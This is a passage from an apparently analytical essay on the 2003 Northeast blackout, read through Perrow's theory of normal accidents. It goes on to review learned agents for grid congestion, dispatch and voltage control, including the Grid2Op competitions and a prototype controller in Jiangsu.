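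The slow phase is evidence of complexity on Perrow's chart, particularly of indirect information, but its coupling was fairly loose. The grid met the N-1 rule until 15:05:41, and for the next hour FirstEnergy could still have prevented the blackout by disconnecting customers. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have been enough.

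### The fast phase

Sammis-Star had not touched a tree. A relay disconnected it because heavy load had come to resemble a short circuit. Relays of this type divide the voltage on a line by the current to get the apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is. Engineers therefore set three zones:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and trips at once.
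- Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, after a short delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and waits a second or two, as a backup in case the equipment nearer the fault doesn't work.

Zone 3 responds to the smallest fall in Z, so an overload can set it off. In the Task Force's model, voltage at the Star substation had dropped to 90.8 per cent of normal while the line carried 120 per cent of its rated current. Dividing 0.908 by 1.2 gives 0.76, so Z was about a quarter lower than at full rated load and normal voltage, and the relay operated as it was set to.

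Within the next five minutes another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to behave like zone 3. At first the grid settled after each loss. Then two more 345,000-volt paths in Ohio tripped, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, and power began to swing back and forth between regions. From 16:10:36 lines tripped in a wave through western Ohio and Michigan. With those paths gone, power surged from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario towards Detroit and Cleveland, and more relays disconnected the lines carrying it. That left the Northeast as an electrical island with too little generation, and it broke into smaller islands, most of which went dark. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

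The grid was tightly coupled in this phase, and the relays made the coupling tighter. The Task Force calls them the "common mode of failure" that sped up the spread. Without them, each overloaded line would have stayed in service until it sagged into something, which might have taken 20 to 30 minutes. One smaller line had held for 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. In that time, operators might have recognised the problem and cut load.

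The Task Force is inconsistent about whether anything could have stopped the cascade after Sammis-Star tripped. In one passage it says that neither operators nor automatic equipment could have. In another it estimates that automatic load-shedding, which disconnects customers when the voltage drops too far, might have contained the overloads. FirstEnergy had no such scheme in northeastern Ohio.

Coupling also varied from place to place. Québec stayed on almost entirely because it connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which pass disturbances less readily but give no instant help when a generator fails. South and west of the blackout, denser networks of higher-voltage lines absorbed the swings. In most of New England, fast automatic load-shedding helped rebalance supply and demand.

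The seven questions have different answers for the alarm software and the relays. The baseline for the alarm software is operators watching the displays themselves, and for the relays it is lines without zone 3 protection.

| Question | Alarm software | Zone 3 relays |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode link? | Yes: one stalled program helped to disable two servers | Yes: similar settings on many lines |
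| New feedback loop? | No | Yes: each trip loads other lines and can trip their relays |
| Interacting controls? | No | Yes: nobody had coordinated line, generator and load-shedding settings to limit a cascade |
| Indirect information? | Yes: operators relied on silence as a sign of health | Yes: the relay infers a fault from a ratio |
| Behaviour nobody understands? | Yes: the failure was new to FirstEnergy's staff | No for one relay, partly for all of them together |
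| Less time to intervene? | Yes: about an hour and a half passed unnoticed | Yes: minutes became seconds |
| Lost fallback? | Partly: displays still worked, but nobody checked them | Yes: they removed lines that could have carried on for a while |

The relays were simple devices with published rules, yet they still get more yes answers than the software. A control device can therefore add complexity and tighten coupling even when engineers fully understand it.

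### How far it was a system accident

A month after the blackout, before the Task Force had reported, a commentator in Gotham Gazette (2003) cited Perrow's 1984 book and called a calamity of this kind "almost inevitable". Perrow describes the causes as a "familiar string of interacting small errors" and stresses that they were independent. He adds that normal accidents often include a mystery, and gives the example of the state estimator's second failure, which he says nobody can explain.

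The final report explains that mystery by identifying the outage of the Stuart-Atlanta line as the likely cause. It also shows fewer independent failures than Perrow's account suggests. FirstEnergy's two servers failed one after the other, at least partly because of the same stalled program, and its three main lines failed because of the same neglected trees. That leaves a generator shutdown, poor tree trimming, a software fault at FirstEnergy and a disabled program at MISO.

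The overgrown trees are the best evidence that the blackout was a component failure accident. If FirstEnergy had cut them back, the three lines would probably have stayed in service. After the lines failed, the other failures followed in an order that a power engineer could explain.

The role of rule-breaking in the blackout is harder to judge. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) counted seven violations, four by FirstEnergy and three by the regional coordinators. None concerned trees, because NERC had no rules on trees. FirstEnergy trimmed on a five-year cycle, and investigators judged its practices about average for the industry. One violation was the failure to return the grid to a safe state after the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line, but this was partly a result of the software failure, because FirstEnergy did not know that it had lost the line.

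Following the rules would not have guaranteed safety either, because the Hanna-Juniper line tripped 26 minutes after the first loss, within the half-hour the rules allowed for recovery. Overgrown trees along several lines had made a second loss in that time much more likely than the N-1 rule assumes.

The case for calling the blackout a system accident rests on what happened in the control rooms. The software faults and the line outages had separate origins, but each made the other worse. If the alarms had worked, operators would have had an hour to deal with the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line. The alarm failure would probably have been only a computer problem, like earlier ones at FirstEnergy, if the lines had stayed in service.

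Under the stricter test in Perrow's 2012 essay, an accident is a system accident only if everyone was trying very hard to be safe. The 2003 blackout does not meet that test, because FirstEnergy gave its operators no simulator training for emergencies, had no effective backup for its monitoring tools and did not routinely check whether its system could survive the next loss. The blackout was still partly a system accident by Perrow's original definition, because a system accident in the monitoring equipment allowed a component failure accident on the power lines to grow into a huge blackout.

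The blackout helps clarify the grid's disputed place on Perrow's chart. That afternoon, the power lines behaved in a mostly linear way, and the complexity came from the computers that operators used to monitor them. Machine-learning controllers would be installed among those computers.

In *Electrical Blackouts*, Apt, Lave and colleagues also argue that the causes of blackouts run much deeper than individual mistakes. They recommend air traffic control as a model for operating the grid, although grid operators cannot separate flows of power as controllers separate aircraft.

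### Deregulation and the reforms

Perrow considers deregulation the deeper cause. Lerner, his main source on the subject, reports that John Casazza, a former utility executive, predicted in 1998 that deregulation would increase the risk of blackouts. Perrow complains that the Task Force declined to consider deregulation's role and postponed the inquiry. He reads its demand for tough new rules as an implicit admission that deregulation had failed. He writes that, as of 2006, the inquiry still had not taken place, apart from some stormy conferences.

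The U.S. and Canadian governments later returned to the subject of competition and reliability. *General Information*, an archived web page of official documents on the blackout, lists workshops on the subject in both countries in September 2005 and a separate report on it. But Perrow is right that the main investigation, which had the most evidence and public attention, left it out.

That investigation did produce evidence on long-distance trading, his main concern. The Task Force found that traded power had very little effect on the overloaded lines in Ohio that afternoon. Star-South Canton was mainly carrying power for local customers, including power to replace Eastlake 5's output. So trading does not explain the slow phase. It may have contributed to the spread, because large flows, which the Task Force describes as normal, were crossing FirstEnergy's grid from states to the south and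 west on their way to Michigan and Ontario, and they shifted to other routes when its lines failed.

Perrow also blames cuts in maintenance. The utility's tree trimming was average for the industry, which doesn't prove his claim but is consistent with it, because competition could have lowered standards at every utility.

The division of authority better supports Lerner's description of control that had become more diffuse. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so MISO lacked formal authority over the utility it was supposed to coordinate. Responsibility for Ohio's grid was split between MISO and PJM, which had no joint procedure for a problem near their boundary. AEP and PJM spent the last minutes before the Star-South Canton line failed discussing a 350-megawatt cut in trades, which would hardly have helped.

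The Task Force first demanded mandatory reliability standards with substantial penalties. It also called for a new way of funding NERC, to make it independent of the companies it oversees, according to the press release reproduced in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*. Congress made the standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Minkel reports in *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* that federal regulators had approved 96 of them by 2008. The standards require utilities to keep trees away from transmission lines and to train operators for critical events, with fines of up to a million dollars a day.

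It is harder to tell whether the reforms worked. Minkel cites a Carnegie Mellon study that found blackouts affecting more than 50,000 people held steady at about 12 a year from 1984 to 2006. But the data end before the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, so the study is not evidence against the reforms. Paul Hines, who co-wrote the study, estimated that a blackout on the scale of 2003 would occur about every 25 years.

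Utilities also began to install phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current and record the time of each reading to the microsecond. Comparing readings from distant places shows whether generators are drifting out of step. The eastern network had none of these units in 2003 and about 100 in 2008. According to Hines, many people have conjectured that such measurements could have prevented the blackout.

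### What a learned controller could have done

A learned controller that read the raw measurements in FirstEnergy's control room could have detected the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line at 15:05, because the data were valid, but ordinary software could have done the same. FirstEnergy already had a program that tested whether the grid could withstand the next loss. It was probably running that afternoon, but nobody looked at the results. A simple warning that the alarm program had stopped would also have helped. The advantage of a learned controller would have been that it could act without waiting for anyone to look, as any closed-loop program does.

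A learned controller would also have needed working servers. FirstEnergy's automatic generation control was a closed-loop program on the same servers as the alarms, and it stopped when they failed, from 14:54 to 15:08 and again from 15:46 to 15:59. The Task Force found no sign that this affected the blackout. A learned controller on those servers would have stopped at the same times. If it ran elsewhere but took its data from a feed that had stopped updating, it might have done worse, because the unchanging values would have looked like a stable grid.

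Working from stale data, MISO's program for monitoring key lines still showed Harding-Chamberlin in service after 15:05, so it did not predict that losing Hanna-Juniper would cause an overload. Its result looked normal but was wrong. MISO's state estimator failed visibly when its model and measurements disagreed, so the staff knew to look for an error. A neural network computes an output from whatever numbers it receives, so it behaves like the monitoring program unless its developers add a check on the inputs.

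*Electrical Blackouts*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the Task Force's conclusion that most control centres did not directly receive voltage and current readings from every facility they needed to watch. Some of the roughly 140 centres had no state estimator, the article adds. A controller trained in a simulator with complete measurements would have encountered missing readings for the first time in operation.

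The trees would have been a problem even with perfect data. Simulators usually treat a line as safe while it is below its rating, but Harding-Chamberlin failed at 44 per cent of its rating when it touched a tree. A controller trained on such a simulator might reasonably have moved power onto Hanna-Juniper, which was also within its rating and had a tree beneath it. Training on random line losses would have prepared the controller for one outage and perhaps two, but three losses in 36 minutes from a shared cause would be very rare in such training unless the developers deliberately included them.

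Even a controller that understood the danger would have had to disconnect customers, because rearranging generation would not have been enough by then. It would have needed to cut 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, before 16:05:57. No controller could have done this quickly, because FirstEnergy had few circuit breakers that could disconnect customers by remote command and sent staff out to switch the rest by hand. Acting earlier would have required a smaller cut. The Task Force modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 and concluded that shedding load then would have kept Sammis-Star in service, though perhaps not Star-South Canton, which already had a tree under it.

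In advisory mode, the controller would have helped only if the operators believed it. They had already dismissed AEP's first two calls because their own screens showed nothing wrong, and they would have needed much more trust to black out part of Cleveland on a hot afternoon than to accept a report of one tripped line. They might have believed the controller if it had listed the open breakers, which they could have checked. They would probably have treated a bare score or an instruction like the other clues they couldn't explain.

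A central controller could have done little once the fast phase began. The control system in Michigan recorded flows every two seconds, and the Task Force notes that it missed the fast swings after 16:10:36. Only local devices could have acted in time. A learned relay might distinguish an overload from a short circuit better than the ratio V/I does, but it would have to do so in the conditions rarest in its training data. Engineers had simpler remedies. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230,000 volts and above. Automatic load-shedding needs only a voltage limit and a time delay, so engineers can work out in advance when it will act.

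## Learned agents for congestion and dispatch

A grid is congested when some line would carry too much power unless operators stepped in. Relieving congestion is routine control-room work, and FirstEnergy's staff could have spent an hour on it in 2003 if they had known that they had lost lines. In 2019 RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Researchers write agents, which are programs that choose an action at each step, to relieve congestion on a simulated grid. Most entries were trained by reinforcement learning, but some used no learning.

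Operators usually relieve congestion by redispatch, which means paying one generator to produce less and another, better placed, to produce more. This is expensive. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) puts Germany's congestion costs for 2024 at about 2.77 billion euros. Operators can instead change the network's layout, or topology, by switching off a line or splitting a substation. A substation has two or more busbars, the heavy conductors to which its lines, generators and customers connect. Dividing these connections between two busbars turns the substation from one junction into two. The circuit breakers for this already exist, so a split costs almost nothing.

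### A constructed example

Suppose two towns draw 90 and 80 megawatts from one substation, which is fed by lines A and B, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. When both lines and both towns are connected to one of the substation's two busbars, the lines' electrical properties determine how they share the load, and A is overloaded at 110 megawatts while B carries 60. An operator can remove the overload by moving line B and the second town to the other busbar. Line A then supplies only the first town and carries 90 megawatts, and line B supplies only the second and carries 80.

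The table also shows a third option, in which the operator leaves the substation whole and pays a power station beside the towns to produce 70 megawatts.

| Arrangement | Load on A and B now | If line A fails |
|---|---|---|
| One busbar | 110 and 60 MW | B has to carry 170 MW. Unless operators quickly disconnect 70 MW of demand, B trips too and both towns go dark. |
| Split substation | 90 and 80 MW | The first town goes dark at once. B stays at 80 MW and the second town notices nothing. |
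| One busbar and 70 MW of local generation | About 65 and 35 MW | B carries 100 MW and both towns keep their supply. |

The split loosens the coupling between the towns, because trouble on A can no longer reach B, but it also removes the first town's second source of supply. Only the local power station, which the operator has to pay for, protects both towns against the loss of a line. If the station breaks down, A is again 10 per cent over its limit, as in the first row of the table, and splitting the substation is then a useful emergency measure.

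An agent rewarded for keeping lines within their limits at low cost would split the substation and leave the power station off. The flows would then be within limits, but the grid would lose some of its protection against the next outage. To detect this, the agent or a program that checks its actions has to simulate that outage as well as the present flows.

### The simulated task

RTE's simulator is called Grid2Op. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, survey the agents that researchers have built for it and compare several design choices in tests of their own. The simulator advances in steps of five minutes. At each step the agent receives the state of the grid, including the load on every line as a fraction of its limit, the output of generators, the demand of customers and the busbar to which each piece of equipment connects.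 It can then do nothing or choose among four kinds of action:

- splitting a substation or joining it up again;
- switching a line off or on;
- changing the output of generators;
- charging or discharging batteries, on grids that have them.

By default, the agent may change only one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing either again. The simulator calculates the new flows. If a line stays over its limit for too long, the simulator disconnects it for at least ten steps, and its power moves to the other lines, which may then overload. The episode ends in a blackout as soon as any customer or generator loses its connection to the grid. Otherwise it runs to its planned end, which in many tests is after four weeks.

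Developers choose their own reward for training. Some give one point for every step the grid survives, and others add points for spare capacity or subtract them for energy losses. Competition scores run from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100. An agent scores 0 if it does as well as taking no action, 80 if it finishes the scenario safely, and up to 20 more for reducing energy losses.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible layouts. If a substation has n pieces of equipment, of which m are not lines, van der Sar and colleagues count

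2^(n−1) − (2^m − 1)

useful ways to divide them between two busbars. The first term counts all the divisions, treating the two busbars as interchangeable, and the second removes those that would leave customers or generators on a busbar with no line. The substation in the example has two lines and two towns, so it has 8 − 3 = 5 layouts. A substation with 12 lines and 4 other connections has 32,753. The competition grid with 36 substations offers 66,810 such actions at every step.

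The first competition used a grid with 14 substations, and later ones used grids with 36 or 118. In 2020 RTE added an opponent, a program that disconnected lines without warning. In 2021 the agent could also raise an alarm to call for a human operator, and it scored more if it named the right part of the grid. RTE limited the number of alarms so that the agent could not protect its score by constantly calling for help. The 2022 competition used the 118-substation grid, with 40 per cent of its energy coming from renewables, chiefly wind and solar. RTE repeated the competition in 2023.

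### How the best agents choose

Most successful agents combine a trained network with hand-written rules and a simulator. A typical one works like this:

1. If every line is below a threshold, commonly about 95 per cent of its limit, the agent leaves the layout alone.
2. If a line is out and the rules allow it, the agent reconnects the line.
3. If a line exceeds the threshold, the network proposes promising actions from a shortlist. One team cut the 66,810 actions to 208.
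4. The agent simulates the proposals one step ahead and takes the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.
5. When the grid is quiet again, the agent returns split substations to their normal layout.

The agent that won in 2022 looks further ahead. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its central component is a tree search. The present state of the grid is the root, each possible action is a branch, and the next state in which a line comes close to its limit is a new node with branches of its own. The search cannot try everything, so at each node it follows the action with the highest value of

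Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average reward the action has earned in the search so far, and P is the probability the trained network gives it. N is the number of times the search has passed through the node, n is the number of times it took the action there, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a node nine times. It took the first action eight times, with Q = 0.8 and P = 0.4, and the second once, with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.6. The first scores 0.8 + 0.4 × 3/9 = 0.93 and the second 0.6 + 0.6 × 3/2 = 1.5, so the search tries the second next, even though its average reward is lower. After a few hundred rounds, the agent picks the branch on which the grid survived longest, and the developers train the network to propose that action in similar states.

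The winning agent also contained a separate program for redispatch. According to *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), which applies the same agent to planning and operator support, the agent compares the best switching action with the best redispatch and chooses whichever reduces the highest line load more. Operators can set it to switch only when the benefit over redispatch is large. The two leading teams of 2023 likewise used reinforcement learning for switching and conventional optimisation for generation. In these competitions, learning contributed mostly to decisions about grid layout and much less to the dispatch of generation.

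### Results with and without line failures

Van der Sar and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of learned agents and an untrained greedy agent on the 14-substation grid, with episodes of 8,064 steps (four weeks). The learned agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning method in this field. Whenever a line passed 95 per cent of its limit, the greedy agent simulated all 133 allowed actions and took the best one.

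| Agent | Steps survived, no attacks on lines | Steps survived, with attacks | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% | under 0.1 ms |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% | about 370 ms |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% | about 2 ms |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% | about 2 ms |

The learned agents are about 180 times faster than the greedy search, but the speed has no practical value on this grid, because the greedy search takes only a third of a second and each step lasts five minutes. Speed would matter more on a larger grid. At the same speed per action, the greedy agent would need about three minutes to try the 66,810 actions of the 36-substation grid, and nearly five months to try every pair of successive actions.

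The attacks had a much larger effect than the choice of agent. No agent completed an attacked episode, and even the greedy search lasted only about two and a half days on average. The opponent may cut lines more often than storms and faults do, so these figures don't predict how soon a real grid would fail. But they show that a perfect score on an undisturbed grid indicates very little about how an agent copes with outages. The N-1 rule is meant for such outages, and the basic version of the simulator does not enforce it.

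One of the survey's experiments tested a restriction that would rule out the split in the example of the two towns. Some developers allow only layouts in which every busbar in use has at least two lines. This restriction reduced the share of undisturbed episodes that the PPO agent completed from 79 to 54 per cent. In episodes with attacks, the agent trained on attacks survived slightly longer, for 6.7 per cent of the steps with the restriction and 5.7 per cent without it. Van der Sar and colleagues found that other training settings improved the restricted agent's result, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But a developer who tests only on undisturbed episodes could easily conclude that the safer set of actions performs worse.

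*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested versions of the AlphaZero approach on a 14-substation grid and concluded that pure reinforcement learning is "not sufficient". A PPO agent restricted to switching survived 40.3 per cent of the steps. A PPO agent with added rules and better tuning survived 91.8 per cent, and the best AlphaZero version 98.4 per cent. These figures average the best result from each of four runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The best AlphaZero version needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the tuned PPO agent. In a similar test by van der Sar and colleagues, the untrained greedy search had already survived every step.

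Zetto and colleagues also found that simple choices worked best. Agents that received only the line loads learned faster and more steadily than agents that received all the measurements. Giving one point for each step survived worked better as a reward than formulas that combined several goals. A search with no guidance from a trained network did almost as well as the original version (7,220 steps against 7,250) after much less training. They suggest that the intelligence in grid control may come more from the search and the physical rules than from what the network has learned. The competition results support this, since the second- and third-placed agents of 2022 used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its search.

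This is fairly reassuring about the risk of such an agent. An engineer can read the rules and repeat the search to find out why the agent chose one action over another. The trained network mainly selects which actions the search evaluates, so if the simulation is accurate, a mistake by the network more often makes the agent miss a good action than take a dangerous one.

### Turning an agent into readable rules

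Another way to deal with an unreadable network is to replace it after training with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a PPO agent on the 14-substation grid, recorded its actions in states where at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, and fitted a tree to the record. The tree has 100 possible endings and reaches one in at most 18 tests.

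The tree chose the same action as the network in 78 per cent of the test states, but it ran the grid better. In 100 new three-week episodes, the tree reached the end 59 times and the network 37 times. Dmitruka and Freivalds explain this partly by the network's incomplete training, which left some randomness in its choice of actions, whereas the tree always took the action it associated with the state. The network was therefore a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that a tree would outperform a well-trained agent.

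The tree also shows how little the agent had learned to do. The tree's first test is which busbar a certain piece of equipment is on. One ending covers about 90 per cent of the recorded cases, and its action is always to rearrange substation 8. Most of the smaller endings visible near the top of the tree rearrange substation 3. An engineer could learn this policy in a few minutes, and might then ask why the utility does not adopt the new layout at substation 8 permanently.

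Readable rules don't guarantee safe results, as the zone 3 relays showed in 2003. In one episode the tree finished the three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. The tree relies mainly on the layout, while the network relied mainly on line loads, so the tree may respond the same way to two situations with the same layout but very different flows. Dmitruka and Freivalds say a real installation would need fixed limits on its actions, a check against possible outages and a conservative fallback.

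### Networks that stand in for the solver

A second kind of learned dispatch starts from the program that control centres already use for economic dispatch, an optimal power-flow solver. In its simplest form it minimises

c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + c₃p₃ + …,

where p₁, p₂, … are the outputs of the generators and c₁, c₂, … their costs per megawatt-hour. The outputs must add up to demand, and every generator and line must stay within its limits. Fuller versions include voltage and reactive power, and take longer to solve.

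Developers can train a neural network to imitate such a solver, using its solutions for many thousands of patterns of demand and weather. The network then gives an answer almost instantly, which is useful when operators want to examine hundreds of possible forecasts. But its answers are approximate, and an ordinary network doesn't guarantee that the outputs add up to demand or stay within limits.

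The two towns can serve again. Suppose the operator requires that either line alone could carry all the power coming in from outside, so that at most 100 megawatts may come in. Outside power is cheap and the local station is expensive. The solver's answer is 100 megawatts from outside and 70 from the station. A network trained on such answers might propose 103 and 66, which exceeds the limit by 3 megawatts and falls 1 megawatt short of demand. Engineers have several ways to deal with this:

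- A repair step can move the proposal to the nearest set of outputs that satisfies every limit, in this case 100 and 70.
- The solver can use the proposal as its starting point, which may save time without changing what counts as a valid answer.
- An ordinary power-flow calculation, which is much quicker than an optimisation, can test the proposal against present limits and against each possible outage. If it fails, the control centre uses the solver's answer.

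The repair step is harder on a real grid than in the example, because adjusting one generator's output changes the flow on many lines, and finding the nearest valid answer is itself an optimisation problem. Repairs are likely to take longest when the grid is under stress and many limits apply at once, which is when operators most need a quick answer.

None of these checks corrects an error in the model that the solver and the checking program share. In 2003 FirstEnergy's rating for the Sammis-Star line was well above the one its neighbours used. A neural network trained on FirstEnergy's solutions would have learned the higher rating, and its results would have passed a check against FirstEnergy's limits.

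Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) used the same idea to speed up switching decisions. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, they trained a network to predict the highest line load after each possible action, so that the agent doesn't have to simulate them all. On the 36-substation grid, the predictions narrow about 67,000 actions to the 512 most promising, and a second network chooses among those. The agent earned 95 per cent of the greedy search's reward in about one two-hundredth of the time. On the 118-substation grid with attacks, it survived 435 of 2,017 steps, about a day and a half of the week, against 113 for a plain PPO agent and 718 for an agent adapted from the 2023 winner. Dogoulis and Cordy used only five test episodes per grid and limited their agent to one action per step where the rules allow several, so prediction may not explain the whole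 gap between it and the stronger agent. Still, the weaker result on the largest grid is a reason to use such predictions to shorten the list of options and leave the final check to a real calculation.

### What the simulators leave out

The basic simulator, rather than the agent, controls voltage and balances generation with demand. In a control room, operators must divide their attention, and sometimes the same equipment, between these tasks and congestion. In Ohio in 2003, low voltage helped trip the Sammis-Star relay, and training based only on line loads would have given an agent no incentive to protect the voltage.

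The simulator also computes steady flows every five minutes and disconnects overloaded lines by a timer. It therefore cannot reproduce the power swings of 2003 or the zone 3 relays that responded to them. It does not represent what happens during a switching action either. Changing from one layout to another can disturb the grid even when both layouts are safe. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) treats this transition as a separate problem, which becomes more pressing as operators switch more often.

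Agents in the competitions receive complete and correct data, and the simulator they use to test actions works the same way as the grid they control. In a real control room, the test would depend on a state estimator and its list of lines in service. That list can be wrong, as MISO's was in 2003, and a tree search using it would then examine hundreds of possible futures on an incorrect model of the grid.

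The most serious omission is that the simulator does not let agents disconnect demand, which Dorfer and colleagues note real operators can do. The episode ends in failure as soon as any customer loses supply, so an agent learns to avoid this whatever the consequences. An agent from these competitions could not have recommended the cut in demand that, by the Task Force's calculation, would have prevented the 2003 blackout. Operators would have to add that option, or keep the decision for themselves and rely on the agent to alert them early enough, as RTE tried to encourage with the alarms of 2021.

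### Work on real grids

RTE intended the competitions to show how learning could help with real-time operation and planning. The results that van der Sar and colleagues survey come from simulated grids, the largest with 118 substations. Switching to relieve congestion is closer to everyday use than learned agents are.

TenneT, which operates the Dutch transmission grid and part of the German one, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests grid layouts to its staff. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple layouts could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20 per cent. The tool covers only eight substations, and it screens options with ordinary flow calculations that are too slow for anything but planning the next day. A learned agent could in principle make such a tool fast enough to use in real time, but staff would then no longer have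 the night to examine a suggestion.

Conventional methods are also improving. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses operating data from TenneT to compute all the best layout plans for a full day from a permitted set, under a simplified model of the N-1 rule. It offers the result as a benchmark for learned methods. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes tests with the German operators on past situations in a grid of about 3,000 buses. The program cut the simulated volume of redispatch by about 7 per cent and typically took 34 minutes to run. Its developers want a person to review the results before anyone applies them.

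A seven per cent cut in volume would save almost 200 million euros a year in German congestion costs, if costs fell in proportion to volume and the past situations were typical. That is a strong incentive to switch more often, whether or not the software uses learning. It is also a reason to compare a learned agent with these programs as well as with a dispatcher working by hand. If the agent matches the programs only in speed, operators need another reason to give up answers that engineers can verify.

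### The seven questions

The baseline is a dispatcher who relieves congestion mainly by redispatch and uses control-room software to test how the grid would handle the next outage. The table compares an agent that switches equipment on its own with a day-ahead tool like TenneT's, where a person makes the decision.

| Question | Agent in closed-loop control | Day-ahead tool in advisory mode |
|---|---|---|
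| Common-mode link? | Yes: one program and one grid model affect every substation it controls | Partly: an error in the shared grid model can mislead the tool and the staff who check it |
| New feedback loop? | Partly: each switch changes the loads that trigger the next, so the agent may switch back and forth | No |
| Interacting controls? | Yes: relays, redispatch and neighbouring operators all respond to the changed flows | Yes, but staff can study the effects beforehand |
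| Indirect information? | Partly: measurements remain, but their meaning depends on the current layout | Partly, for the same reason |
| Behaviour nobody understands? | Yes for a neural network alone, less for a search or a decision tree | Little: staff can repeat the calculation |
| Less time to intervene? | Yes: it acts within a five-minute step, usually with a line already near its limit | No |
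| Lost fallback? | Yes, if splits replace local generation that protected against the next outage | Only if planners accept the same trade |

Switching can make operators' experience of the grid less useful in a way that redispatch does not. Redispatch leaves the lines connected as before, so an experienced dispatcher can still estimate the effect of losing one. A split changes those connections. Han and colleagues point out that a change of layout can affect flows and stability across the whole grid, whereas changes to generation act more locally. After a split, the dispatcher's experience of how the grid responds to an outage may therefore no longer apply, and every model of the grid in every control room has to include the change.

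How much this adds to complexity depends on how many layouts the agent uses. In van der Sar and colleagues' undisturbed test, the PPO agent had up to 5 of the 14 substations away from their normal layout at once, and used about 28 different substation settings. One simple way to reduce this variety is to return substations to their normal layout when the grid is quiet, which also raised the share of completed episodes from 79 to as much as 89 per cent.

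The activation threshold is harder to choose. An agent trained and tested with a threshold of 99 per cent completed 93 per cent of the undisturbed episodes and used only about 14 settings. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it completed 13 per cent and used about 77. Waiting therefore leaves operators with a simpler grid but almost no margin on the most heavily loaded line by the time the agent acts. On Perrow's chart, the higher threshold means less complexity and tighter coupling. The higher threshold suits the simulator, where an undisturbed line does not fail below its limit, but the lines that touched trees in 2003 failed below theirs.

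In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026), Bastianel, Ergun and Roald consider it impractical for operators to optimise the grid's layout in real time, and propose choosing a small set of layouts in advance for different combinations of wind and demand. This gives up some savings, since the best layout can differ greatly from one hour to the next, as *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) found on data from two European operators. But engineers could test a dozen layouts against every single outage, adjust the relays for each and train dispatchers on all of them. A learned agent could then decide when to switch between layouts that the staff already knew.

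## A learned voltage controller in Jiangsu

A learned voltage controller has come closer to daily operation than the switching agents of the French competitions, which ran on simulated grids. In November 2019 engineers installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, the part of China's State Grid that serves a coastal province north of Shanghai. A team at GEIRI North America, a State Grid research institute in San Jose, California, developed it from their earlier controller, Grid Mind. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois uses almost the same name, GridMind, for a different system, which explains options to operators and makes recommendations.

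### Why voltage has to stay in a band

Engineers usually express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. On a 220,000-volt line, 0.97 means about 213,000 volts. When voltage falls, many devices draw more current to get the same power, which lowers the voltage further and can end in a collapse. High voltage strains insulation and makes equipment disconnect to protect itself, as it did in the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025.

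Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Every large generator has an automatic regulator that does one or the other to hold the generator's voltage at a set-point, and it reacts to disturbances much faster than a person could. Operators choose the set-points and can also switch on capacitors, which supply reactive power, or reactors, which absorb it.

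The Jiangsu agent chooses set-points and leaves the regulators in place. If its server failed, the regulators would keep holding the last values they received, so the failure would probably do no immediate harm.

### The test on a small grid

Diao, Wang and colleagues trained the original Grid Mind in simulation and tested it on a standard research grid with 14 buses, as described in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Grid Mind*, a set of slides by Shi and Wang (2019), describes the task. The simulator changed demand at random to between 60 and 120 per cent of normal. The agent read the voltages and power flows and picked one of 120 combinations of set-points for five generators, aiming to bring every voltage to between 0.95 and 1.05. Shi and Wang report that it began to master the task after 10,000 rounds.

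Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, found the task easier than it seemed. Even at the highest demand, the lowest voltage on this grid was about 1.01, so demand never pulled it below the band. But the standard version of the grid starts with three generators set above 1.05. The agent had learned two combinations of set-points that worked in every scenario, and an engineer could have written both down as simple instructions.

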